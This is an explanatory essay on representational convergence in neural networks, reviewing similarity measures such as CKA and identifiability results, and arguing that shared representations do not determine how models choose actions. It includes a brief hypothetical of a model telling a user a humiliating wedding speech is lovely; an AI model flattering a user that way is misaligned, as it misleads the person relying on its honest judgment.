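# Why similar internal representations do not settle how AI models choose actions

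## Representations, readouts and the claim that models converge

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to organise information about the world in similar ways. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. Two networks can start from different random weights, learn from different data and differ in design, and still treat the same things as similar. For example, both will place a photograph of a spaniel nearer to one of a terrier than to one of a lorry. Machine-learning researchers have measured this similarity since about 2015. In 2024, four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed that capable models are converging on a single statistical representation of reality.

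Some people further conclude that models that represent the world alike will also pursue similar goals or behave similarly. Whether that follows depends on how a model gets from representing a situation to acting in it.

### From input to action

Software splits a language model's input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. At each layer, the model recomputes every token's vector from its current value and the vectors of the tokens before it. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. After the last layer, the model multiplies the newest token's vector by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities, and the software picks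 either the most probable token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. It then adds that token to the input and runs the computation again.

Actions come from the same process. A model that can search the web or delete files does so by writing a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that names the tool and its settings. A program outside the model recognises the format, runs the tool and adds the result to the input. Whether a file is deleted therefore depends on which tokens are selected at a few positions in the text. A small difference in scores at one of those positions can change everything that follows.

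Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, write a network $f$ as a chain of $L$ layers. Cutting the chain after layer $l$ gives two parts:

$$f = \underbrace{f^{(L)} \circ \cdots \circ f^{(l+1)}}_{\text{readout}} \; \circ \; \underbrace{f^{(l)} \circ \cdots \circ f^{(1)}}_{\text{representation}}$$

The representation of an input is the pattern of activations it produces at layer $l$. The readout is all the computation after that layer, which turns the representation into an output or action. (Some authors keep the word "readout" for the final matrix alone. The wider sense suits questions about behaviour better, because the layers in between also shape the choice.)

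The investigator chooses the layer at which to divide a network into representation and readout. Near the input, the representation holds little more than the words, and the readout is almost the whole network. After the last layer, the readout is a single matrix multiplication. Saying that two models "have the same representation" therefore means little until someone names the layers.

A disposition is a stable tendency to choose certain actions in certain situations. Suppose a man asks two models what they think of the speech he will give at his sister's wedding, which includes a joke that will humiliate her. Both models may classify the joke correctly, in that either would call it cruel if he asked about it. One raises the problem without being asked, as it does for most people who bring it a flawed draft. The other tells him the speech is lovely. These models differ in disposition, however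 similar their internal representations are. Tendencies to refuse, to deceive or to defer to a user's correction are dispositions in the same sense.

### Two ways to score similarity

Researchers compare models by their representational geometry, meaning the distances, angles and neighbourhoods among the representations of many inputs. They cannot compare activations one by one, because the five-hundredth number in one model's vector has no counterpart in the other's, and the vectors may differ in length. On their project's web page, Huh and colleagues at MIT give the example of a text model and an image model, which agree if "apple" and "orange" are about as similar in the text model as pictures of the two fruits are in the image model.

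Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this for every pair of inputs at once. Feed the same $n$ inputs to models A and B. For model A, fill an $n \times n$ table $K$ whose entry $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of the vectors for inputs $i$ and $j$, a number that is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Fill a table $L$ for model B in the same manner. Subtract averages so that every row and column of each table sums to zero, which gives $\bar K$ and $\bar L$. Then

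$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} \bar K_{ij} \bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} \bar K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} \bar L_{ij}^2}}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, with each treated as one long list. It runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 when one table is a positive multiple of the other. Rotating all of a model's vectors together, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the cosine.

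Neighbour overlap asks for less. For each input $i$, list its $k$ nearest neighbours in model A, $N_k^A(i)$, and in model B, $N_k^B(i)$, and take the share that the lists have in common:

$$\mathrm{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

If three of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, that input scores 0.3. Two unrelated models would score about $k/(n-1)$ by chance, which is just under 0.01 for $k = 10$ neighbours among $n = 1{,}024$ inputs. The measure ignores how far away the neighbours are, so stretching all the long distances in one model while keeping their order leaves neighbour overlap unchanged but can lower CKA.

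Both scores measure representational similarity. Klabunde and colleagues use "functional similarity" for comparisons of outputs. They warn that each kind of similarity gives only a partial view, because models with similar representations can produce different outputs, and models with different representations can produce similar outputs. This mismatch can be described precisely in mathematical terms.

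Two further tools, probing and steering, work inside a single model. A probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, that a researcher trains on activations to test whether they contain certain information. For example, a researcher might record a model's activations on several thousand true and false sentences, fit the probe on half of them and test whether it correctly sorts the rest. Success means the information can be decoded, though the readout may not use it. In steering, the researcher adds a fixed direction to the activations while the model runs and checks whether the output changes. This direction is often the average activation on one kind of prompt minus the average on another. Because steering changes the computation, it can provide evidence about whether the model uses the information, as well as whether the information is present.

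The stage of training also matters. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and it may continue a question with more questions as readily as with an answer. Post-training then gives the model an assistant's behaviour by training it on example conversations, ratings of answers and tasks with checkable results. This later training can instil or remove traits such as the candour or flattery in the wedding example.

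### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The early evidence for convergence came from stitching, which joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a small trained map. If the combined network still performs well, the two halves are compatible apart from differences the map can correct. Lenc and Vedaldi showed in 2015 that image networks trained on different datasets can be stitched together and still perform well, and that their early layers are more interchangeable than their later ones.

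In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) combined such findings into the claim that networks with different objectives, data and modalities (images, text, sound) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Training data are the shadows, and the hypothesis is that models recover more and more of the reality that casts them.

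"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 image models by measuring, for each of 1,000 photographs of places, how many of the photograph's ten nearest neighbours each pair of models shared. It also fitted probes on each model for 19 other image-classification tasks and counted how many the model solved. The models that solved the most tasks had closely matching representations, while the weak models' representations differed from one another. The models' training data varied widely, but their methods varied less. Sixty of the 78 were ResNets, a single family of architectures, and had been trained contrastively, which means they learned to tell matching pairs of images from mismatched ones.

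The second experiment compared vision models, given only 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, with language models, given only the captions. Huh and colleagues computed neighbour overlap for every pairing of a vision layer with a language layer and kept the highest score. Overlap rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text. Models from the CLIP family, which learn from images and text together, scored higher still, though their overlap fell somewhat after further training to classify images.

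The paper offers reasons why this should happen. Every extra task rules out some representations that cannot support it, so a model that must do many things has fewer to choose from. Larger models can express more functions and are likelier to get near the best one, if a best one exists. And deep networks lean towards simple solutions, which narrows the field again. There is also a proof for an idealised world. Take a learner whose objective is to judge whether two observations occurred close together in time. At its optimum the inner product of two representations equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of the observations:

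$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

The fraction measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. If pictures and sentences each captured every event completely and one-to-one, their co-occurrence statistics would be the same, and so would the geometry. Real captions leave things out (the word "apple" does not specify the apple's colour), and Huh and colleagues accept that the proof does not cover that case. However, they found that longer, more detailed captions brought the two kinds of model closer.

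The highest overlap found between language and vision models was 0.16, on a measure whose maximum is 1. On average, then, fewer than two of an input's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. That is far more than chance would produce but far from a full match, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or major differences still to be explained.

They represented each caption by the average of its tokens' vectors. Their appendix reports no strong alignment when they instead used the last token's vector, from which a language model computes its next word. The last token of a bare caption is not a decision point, and when they used a prompt that left a blank to fill in, the last token's vector did show a similar, slightly weaker trend. Still, the headline result concerns an average that the model itself never computes in producing an output.

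### What survived 2026

Several groups have since re-examined this evidence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that model size inflates similarity scores. Two sets of unrelated random vectors get a CKA score above zero, and the excess grows with the ratio of vector length to number of inputs, which reached 8 in the 2024 setup. Depth also inflates scores, because deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the highest score. Bigger models are both wider and deeper, so a rising trend in similarity may reflect only their size.

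The remedy is to shuffle the pairing, so that each caption goes with the wrong picture, and repeat the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. The score $\tau$ that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time becomes the new zero, and a raw score $s$ is calibrated to $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or to zero if that is negative. Over 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The three researchers concluded that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on global geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

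Neighbour overlap also depends on the size of the pool. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, two models may agree on a neighbour because nothing closer is available. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the pool to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the overlap at ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Given a picture of a car, the vision model now found cars in the same pose, while the language model found captions about the same make. The lower overlap is still far above chance, which shrinks as the pool grows, so the models do share something. Koepke and colleagues take it to be broad categories rather than fine detail. They also found that the upward trend with language ability levels off among recent models.

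*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contrast between local and global similarity mixes two questions: how far apart the inputs are, and whether one compares relations or distances. The paper builds a global measure of relations alone by joining all the inputs into a tree with the shortest possible total length for each model, then counting the links that two models' trees share. After calibration, this measure rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did. The paper then required the lengths of shared links to agree too, using a setting that cuts a link's weight by nearly two thirds for a 1% mismatch. Less than 6% of the original agreement remained, both locally and globally. A stricter test is bound to lower agreement, so the more informative result is that the rise with model size also flattened. On this account,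 models converge on which inputs are linked but mostly not on the distances between them.

The most recent paper, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), shows that the vanishing CKA trend can result from how Gröger and colleagues calibrated the scores. A shuffled CKA score depends on a layer's effective dimension, which varies between layers. When the maximum over all pairs of layers is calibrated, the pair with the highest chance level sets the threshold, which can rise faster than the real score as models grow. In the LLaMA-1 family, this calibration turned a size trend of 0.68 into −0.85. With the layers fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, and with the 2024 preprocessing, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families tested. Shi, Han and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Two of the four families had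 only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend of either sign. Preprocessing matters as much, since at mid depth in the BLOOMZ family a plainer normalisation of the activations reversed the trends of both CKA and neighbour overlap.

Shi and colleagues also weaken the other two results. Nearly nine in ten of the tree branches that models share join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the global measure largely repeats the local one. And overlap collapses in larger pools at least partly because the number of neighbours stays at ten while the pool grows, which makes the test finer. The size of the drop depends on which models are compared. As the pool grew from 256 to 16,384 inputs, overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but overlap between copies of one small language model trained from different random seeds hardly changed.

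That last comparison is closest to the question of behaviour, which usually concerns two language models. Much of the dispute over the hypothesis is about image and text representations, where agreement is hardest to get. Representations agree far more closely between language models that share data and design, so even someone who doubts that these models act alike should accept that their representations have a good deal of geometry in common.

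### From representing alike to acting alike

The argument is that capable models will act alike, because they come to represent the world alike and what a model does depends on how it represents its situation. Someone who knows one capable model could then predict the rest. Some hopes for AI alignment depend on a version of this argument.

The first premise holds in a weakened form, mainly for neighbour relations. The second is true but incomplete, since the action also depends on the readout. The convergence studies hardly address the readout. Their inputs were photographs, videos and captions, none of which calls for a decision. Huh and colleagues came closest to measuring behaviour when they found that language models whose geometry was closer to that of a strong vision model did better on questions of common sense and school mathematics. But two models can do equally well on such a test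 and treat the man with the wedding speech quite differently.

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the hypothesis as largely unexplored for models that must predict how actions change the world. The philosophical critique *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) says a stronger version of the hypothesis may need a "more active, task-based analysis of representation".

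The inference does have some basis. A readout is part of the same network as the layers before it, so training on many tasks, ample capacity and a bias toward simple solutions shape it too. Two base models that learn to predict much the same text have the same target for the whole network, so their outputs should come to resemble each other. Post-training ends this similarity in targets because developers choose different ones for it. Most of the language models in these comparisons, including LLaMA-1, OpenLLaMA and Pythia, are base models that had not been post-trained.

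## What theory says a similarity score leaves undetermined

Shared training might make readouts converge too, but similar representations do not guarantee that they will. A few small mathematical models show how much a readout can vary while the representation stays the same.

### Identical representations, different choices

Suppose a user asks how to make a strong pesticide at home. A model can refuse, help in part (by explaining how such products work and naming a safer one) or help in full. Suppose the activations at some layer encode each action's predicted benefit to the user and predicted harm to others, which are (0, 0) for refusal, (0.6, 0.2) for partial help and (1, 1) for full help. The readout computes a weighted sum of the two predictions for each action, using the same weights every time, and selects the action with the highest sum.

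Three models share these activations exactly and differ only in their weights:

| Weights (help, harm) | Refuse | Partial help | Full help | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | 0 | 0.2 | −1 | Partial help |
| (1, −0.2) | 0 | 0.56 | 0.8 | Full help |
| (1, −4) | 0 | −0.2 | −3 | Refuse |

If the activations also match on every other request, each pair of models gets a CKA of 1 and a neighbour overlap of 1. A probe that reads predicted harm from one model would work on the other two without retraining. The models predict the same outcomes but choose different actions. If the weight on help is fixed at 1 and the weight on harm is −λ, a model helps fully when λ is below 0.5, helps partially when λ is between 0.5 and 3, and refuses when λ is above 3. Nobody could recover λ by comparing the activations, because λ is part of the readout.

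Models can also choose the same actions when their representations differ. A fourth model could represent harm on a scale ten times larger, so that its pairs are (0, 0), (0.6, 2) and (1, 10), and have weights of (1, −0.2). Its totals would be 0, 0.2 and −1, the same as the first model's, so the two models would act alike on every request. But distances in the fourth model depend mostly on harm, so its geometry differs from the first model's and CKA falls.

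These are toy models, and a real network might not compute help and harm as separate numbers, but they show that identical representations at one layer don't entail identical actions. Someone who expects the actions to match must also assume something about the readout, for example that developers trained both models on the same examples of when to refuse. A similarity score provides no evidence for that assumption, which concerns the training targets.

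### What a score near 1 can hide

Separately trained models never have identical representations, so it matters which differences affect a similarity score. Suppose two models share ten uncorrelated directions in their activations, each with variance 1 across inputs. Each model also has an eleventh direction, with variance 0.1, that is unrelated to the shared ten and to anything in the other model. Each model refuses when its activation along its eleventh direction is positive and complies otherwise.

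With many inputs, CKA can be written in terms of covariances between directions. Let $C_{AB}$ be the table of covariances between model A's directions and model B's, and $C_{AA}$ and $C_{BB}$ the tables within each model. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert C_{AB}\rVert^2}{\lVert C_{AA}\rVert\,\lVert C_{BB}\rVert} = \frac{10 \times 1^2}{\sqrt{10 \times 1^2 + 0.1^2}\,\sqrt{10 \times 1^2 + 0.1^2}} = \frac{10}{10.01} \approx 0.999,$$

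where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The eleventh direction adds nothing to the numerator and only 0.01 to each sum in the denominator. If the two refusal signals are independent and symmetric about zero, the models agree on whether to refuse only half the time, no better than two coin tosses.

The disagreement barely lowers CKA because CKA squares variances, so a direction with a tenth of the variance counts for a hundredth as much. The private direction's variance could rise to about 0.3 before CKA fell below 0.99. The readout can make up for the low variance, since a weight about three times larger gives the private direction as much influence on the output as any shared direction. Calibrating the score against shuffled data would not help, because the agreement on the ten shared directions is real.

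Some measures are less sensitive to variance. Canonical correlation analysis, one of the older measures in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, finds the direction in each model that correlates best with a direction in the other, then the next best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The mean canonical correlation is the average of these correlations. In this example it is 10/11, or about 0.91, because ten of the correlations are 1 and the last is 0. This score shows the difference more clearly, but with a thousand shared directions it would be 0.999 again. The measure also fails when the activations have more dimensions than there are inputs, because it then rates any two full-rank representations as equivalent.

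In general, a direction's importance to the action depends on the readout, but these measures use only the activations. The example cannot show how often real models encode a decision in a low-variance direction, which has to be tested empirically.

### What training leaves free

Both examples used a readout chosen by hand. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies how much freedom remains after training in a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network has two layers and no non-linear step. It multiplies an input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ to get a hidden representation $h = W_1x$, then multiplies $h$ by $W_2$ to get the output. Training minimises the squared error on a set of examples. If the hidden layer is wide enough, every local minimum of the error is also a global one, so all the solutions training can settle on fit the examples equally well.

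The training examples constrain only the product $W_2W_1$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves every output unchanged, because the two changes cancel. But the table of inner products between hidden representations goes from $H^\top H$ to $H^\top Q^\top Q H$, where the columns of $H$ are the representations of the training inputs. The table stays the same for every $H$ only if $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. In the fourth pesticide model, for example, $Q$ stretched the representation of harm tenfold and the readout shrank it back.

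Braun and colleagues worked out the whole set of solutions and showed that the hidden layer can also carry features of the input that have no bearing on the task, as long as the readout ignores them or cancels them. They illustrated this with a task of placing items in a hierarchy, finding a perfect solution whose hidden representations form the shape of an elephant. In simulations, they then moved a network at random through the set of solutions. A linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start soon failed, although the network's outputs had not changed.

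Comparisons between networks were no more informative about function. When Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's, the fit was on average only slightly better for networks that computed the same function. The fit depended most on which kind of solution each network had reached.

Trained networks do often resemble each other, so something must narrow the choice. Braun and colleagues considered several pressures that might do so. Robustness to noisy inputs is no help, because the expected error depends on the hidden layer only through the product $W_2W_1$. Accuracy on new data also leaves the hidden layer free. Robustness to noise in the weights is different. With suitably scaled noise, and $P$ training examples, the expected error is

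$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2 + c\right),$$

where $X$ holds the training inputs and $c$ does not depend on the noise. An error in a readout weight has more effect when the hidden activations are large, and an error in a first-layer weight has more effect when the readout weights are large. Both cannot be made small together, because their product is fixed.

A network with one hidden unit shows the trade-off. If the input is 1 and the two weights must multiply to 4, noise in the weights disturbs the output more when the sum of their squares is larger. That sum is 17 for the pair (1, 4), but its minimum is 8, reached only at (2, 2) and (−2, −2). In a wider network, the best solutions also differ only by a rotation or reflection, which does not change CKA. Networks trained on the same task that are as robust as possible to noise in their weights must therefore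 have the same geometry. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-specific.

That is an argument for convergence, but the geometry it fixes does not determine which answer a network gives to which request. In their solution, the table of inner products between hidden representations is the matrix square root of the corresponding table for the training targets (after removing any part of the targets that the inputs cannot predict). The targets therefore affect the geometry only through how similar they are to one another. Suppose one network learns to answer "refuse" to harmful requests and "comply" to harmless ones, and another learns the reverse on the same requests. Two requests get the same answer from the second network exactly when they get the same answer from the first. The hidden geometry is therefore identical and CKA is 1, though the networks give opposite answers to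 every request. This follows from the formula, even though robustness fully determines the geometry in this case.

Braun and colleagues found similar behaviour in the non-linear networks they could test. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its hidden activations for 1,024 training images until the activations, viewed together, resembled a picture of two elephants. The network's predicted label stayed the same for every image in the training set. They also changed networks without altering their output at all, for instance by adding hidden units that the readout ignores. Most of the enlarged networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when noise was added to their weights, as the linear theory suggests.

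Producing the elephants took deliberate effort, though. Ordinary training from small initial weights had produced a task-specific representation, so the existence of strange solutions doesn't mean training will find them. Braun and colleagues describe the pull towards task-specific representations as "an inductive bias rather than a general principle". Shi and colleagues proved a related result for a linear autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. The training procedure determines which invertible map the final layer undoes, and so whether distances agree between runs. Such results call for caution, because in Shi and colleagues' own experiments, trained networks outside the theorems' assumptions contradicted several of the predictions.

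### The proof that similarity is sufficient

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity. This does not contradict the results above, because they use "functional similarity" in a different sense from Braun and colleagues.

Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the correct answer in some task, and $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ two representations. The conditional mutual information $I(Y; Z_2 \mid Z_1)$ is the amount that learning $Z_2$ tells someone about $Y$ when they already know $Z_1$. Almudévar and Ortega call the representations functionally similar for that task if

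$$I(Y; Z_2 \mid Z_1) = I(Y; Z_1 \mid Z_2) = 0,$$

which means that each contains everything the other does about the answer. They call them representationally similar if the same holds with the input $X$ in place of $Y$. The theorem then takes one step. If the input determines the answer, and $Z_2$ adds nothing about the input once $Z_1$ is known, then it cannot add anything about the answer either.

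The three pesticide models satisfy this definition for every such task because their representations are the same, yet they choose three different actions. Almudévar and Ortega note that the definition doesn't require two actual readouts (which they call task heads) to make the same predictions. The predictions would be equivalent only if both heads were "perfect", able to extract all the available information. The theorem therefore concerns what someone could learn from a representation, and doesn't show how a model currently uses it. For example, given the activations of the model that helps in full, an engineer could train a new readout that refuses exactly when the most cautious model does.

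Almudévar and Ortega also prove a version for readers of limited ability, such as linear maps, which is closer to practice. It still requires that each representation can be converted into the other without loss. In the example with eleven directions, a linear map can reconstruct 10/10.1 of the variance of one model's activations from the other's. This scores 0.99 on their scale, but the missing 1% is the entire refusal signal, so functional similarity fails completely for the task of predicting the first model's refusals. A result about perfect similarity therefore does not extend to near-perfect similarity without a further condition on the task.

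Their experiments suggest that inferring functional similarity from a high representational similarity score often works. Across 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers, the chance that one network's readout could use the other's activations with little loss of accuracy (after stitching) approached 1 as representational similarity approached 1. High functional similarity was also common when representational similarity was low, as the theory allows. But the networks were tested on the tasks they had been trained on, and training probably gave plenty of variance to the directions that distinguish the classes. The experiments also included no transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, and compared networks only with others of the same broad type.

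### Where to cut the network

A good objection is that these examples depend on a convenient choice of where to cut the network. Each layer after the cut produces its own representation, and the last one must contain the decision. In the pesticide example, a later layer might contain the totals for the three actions, which are (0, 0.2, −1) in one model and (0, −0.2, −3) in another. Comparing the models at that layer would show the difference.

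The objection is right that two models will behave the same way if their activations match at every layer and their final matrices also match. Klabunde and colleagues make the same point in their survey, noting that if two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference.

Comparing the models at a layer where the decision has already been computed rescues the inference, but makes it nearly circular. The original argument was appealing because agreement about the world would let us predict behaviour we had not yet observed. If the comparison has to be made at such a late layer, we are comparing decisions, and could just as well run both models on the same requests and compare what they do.

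Comparing the models' outputs instead of their hidden layers does not solve the problem with the scores either. Klabunde and colleagues point out that any measure unaffected by the order of the coordinates, such as CKA, will score two outputs as equivalent even when they assign 100% probability to different classes. Ignoring order makes sense in a hidden layer, where the order of the units is arbitrary, but in the output the order distinguishes "refuse" from "comply".

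Closeness near the output does constrain the choice when it is measured in the right way. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the two models' final vectors for the same input, in the same coordinates, and suppose for now that both models use the same final matrix, with a row $w_y$ for each token $y$. The score of token $y$ in model A is $w_y \cdot h_A$. If A prefers $y$ to $y'$ by a margin $m = (w_y - w_{y'}) \cdot h_A$, then B's margin is at least

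$$m - \lVert w_y - w_{y'}\rVert\,\lVert h_A - h_B\rVert ,$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So B also prefers $y$ whenever the distance between the two vectors is less than $m / \lVert w_y - w_{y'}\rVert$. With a margin of 0.5 and a difference of length 2 between the rows, B's vector could be anywhere within 0.25 of A's without changing the order of those two tokens. If this holds for every rival token, the two models have the same most probable token.

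This guarantee requires much more than a high CKA. It applies to one input at a time, so the vectors must be close on the inputs where the decision matters, not just on average. It gives no protection where the margin is small. And if the models have different final matrices, the map that lines up their vectors must also line up the matrices. When $h_A = M h_B$ for some invertible matrix $M$, the scores agree, up to a constant added to all of them, only if the differences between A's rows equal $M^{-\top}$ times the corresponding differences between B's. In the pesticide example, $M$ is the identity and the representations match perfectly, but the readout weights do not meet this condition.

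### From equal outputs back to representations

A separate line of theory runs in the other direction. It asks whether two models with the same outputs must have the same representations, and under certain conditions the answer is yes, up to an invertible linear map. Results of this kind are called identifiability results. Roeder and colleagues (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved one for a broad family of models that includes language models trained to predict the next token. Every model in the family computes

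$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)},$$

where $f(x)$ is the final vector for input $x$, and $g(y)$ is the row of the final matrix for token $y$.

The proof is short. Choose a reference token $y_0$ and write $g_0(y) = g(y) - g(y_0)$. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of $y$ and $y_0$ is then $f(x)\cdot g_0(y)$. If a second model, with functions $f'$ and $g'$, gives the same probabilities, then $f(x)\cdot g_0(y) = f'(x)\cdot g_0'(y)$ for every input and token. Now pick as many tokens as the vectors have dimensions, and put their $g_0$ vectors into the columns of a matrix $L$, and the second model's into $L'$. The equations become $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$, and if $L$ is invertible,

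$$f(x) = A f'(x), \qquad A = L^{-\top}L'^{\top}.$$

The same argument applied to the tokens gives $g_0(y) = A^{-\top}g_0'(y)$, which is the matching condition on the final matrices from the previous section.

The result assumes that the two models assign equal probabilities for every input and every token, and that they use the same vocabulary and vectors of the same length. It also assumes that the vectors $f(x)$ span the whole space and that the vectors $g_0(y)$ do too, which is known as the diversity condition. This condition is easy to meet in language models because they have many more tokens than dimensions. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

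*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes the requirements on diversity and length. Without them, equal outputs guarantee a linear match only for the part of each vector that affects the probabilities, and the rest can be distorted arbitrarily. For example, if the final vectors have three dimensions and the rows of the final matrix vary in only two, the third dimension can hold anything without affecting the predictions.

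Marconato and colleagues also show which findings about one model hold for other models with the same outputs. For example, a linear probe on a model's representation of a text might predict how the model would answer the question "Is the text written in English?" If this property lies in the part of the vectors that affects the probabilities, either every model with those outputs has it or none does.

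This is a good explanation of why base models should grow alike. If two models had enough capacity to capture the true distribution of text, and training succeeded in making them do so, their outputs would be equal, so their final representations would match in this sense. Roeder and colleagues found that learned representations did move towards a linear match as models and datasets grew. Marconato and colleagues caution that real models depart from this ideal because they have a fixed number of dimensions and give every possible sequence some probability, while many sequences never occur in real text.

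#### When the outputs are only close

Separately trained models never have exactly equal outputs, so the result is useful in practice only if it still holds when outputs differ slightly. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that it can fail in this case. They measured the difference between outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure, which language model training in effect reduces. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first model's probabilities to the second's, weighted by the first model's probabilities.

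In one experiment, both models in each pair had representations that formed one cluster per label, but they differed in which clusters were next to each other. Lengthening the rows of the final matrix made both models almost certain of the same labels. The KL divergence between their output distributions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations never rose above 0.001. The remaining differences in output were all in labels to which both models gave almost no probability.

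A network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, also learned different representations in different training runs. In one run the cluster for trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another it lay between cars and horses. The test losses were nearly equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between the representations was 0.55. The outputs were not close either (the divergence was about 1.1), so this example shows that equally good models can differ internally, but not that models with nearly equal outputs do. The representations also had only two dimensions, which is unusually few. In other experiments, on artificial data, wider networks learned closer outputs and more similar representations.

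One measure of output difference does constrain how similar two models' representations are. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) compares the models' logits (the scores before they become probabilities) after centring them to sum to zero for each input. If the average squared distance between the two sets of centred logits is small enough, the mean canonical correlation between the models' final vectors must be high. The KL divergence between their outputs is also at most half that average.

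The KL divergence usefully bounds the distance between two models' scores only if no token's probability is too close to zero. If every probability is at least $\tau$, the squared score distance is at most $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$ times the divergence. With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so that factor is at least 23 million. Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on $\tau$ cannot be improved much, so the bound is useless for language models. They also found that small models trained to match a larger model's probabilities often lost concepts that a linear probe could read from the larger model, while those trained to match its scores kept more of them.

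The difference between the two measures matters for dispositions because some of the behaviour people worry about is rare. Suppose that in some situation one model issues a command to delete a user's files with probability one in a million, and another does so with probability one in a billion. The KL divergence between them at that step is about 0.000006, which no ordinary comparison would detect, even though the first model is a thousand times more likely to delete the files. Agreement on typical inputs is also weak evidence because, as Klabunde and colleagues note, models may agree on a set of inputs because the inputs are easy, and unusual inputs tend to bring out differences.

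The identifiability theorem also does not let us infer outputs from representations alone, because the equivalence stated in the 2026 paper covers the final vectors and the final matrix together. The equivalence does imply that two models with different dispositions must differ in their final vectors, their final matrices or both, which agrees with the correct part of the objection about the cut. For earlier layers, where most of the comparisons in the convergence literature were made, nobody has an identifiability result for models of this general kind. Nielsen and colleagues list this as an open problem.

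## Classifiers that share features and decide differently

Researchers can recreate the case of the three pesticide models in a real network by retraining only the last layer and freezing the others. The activations that feed the last layer then stay the same on every input, so any change in the network's decisions comes from that layer.

### Retraining the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson ran this experiment on classifiers that had learned to use misleading cues. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, contains photographs of birds pasted onto unrelated backgrounds, and the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. All but 240 of its 4,795 training pictures show landbirds on land or waterbirds on water, so a network can score well by looking for water. To detect this, researchers group the test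 pictures by bird type and background and report the lowest accuracy in any group, called worst-group accuracy.

Kirichenko and colleagues first trained a whole network on the skewed data in the ordinary way, starting from a ResNet-50 pretrained on photographs for images and from the language model BERT for text. They then froze the network, replaced its last layer with a new linear classifier, and fitted that classifier to the activations from a small held-out set. Every group was equally common in this set, so the cue no longer helped predict the label. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

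| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Worst-group accuracy, before and after | Average accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird or waterbird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
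| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a gender, race or religion | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

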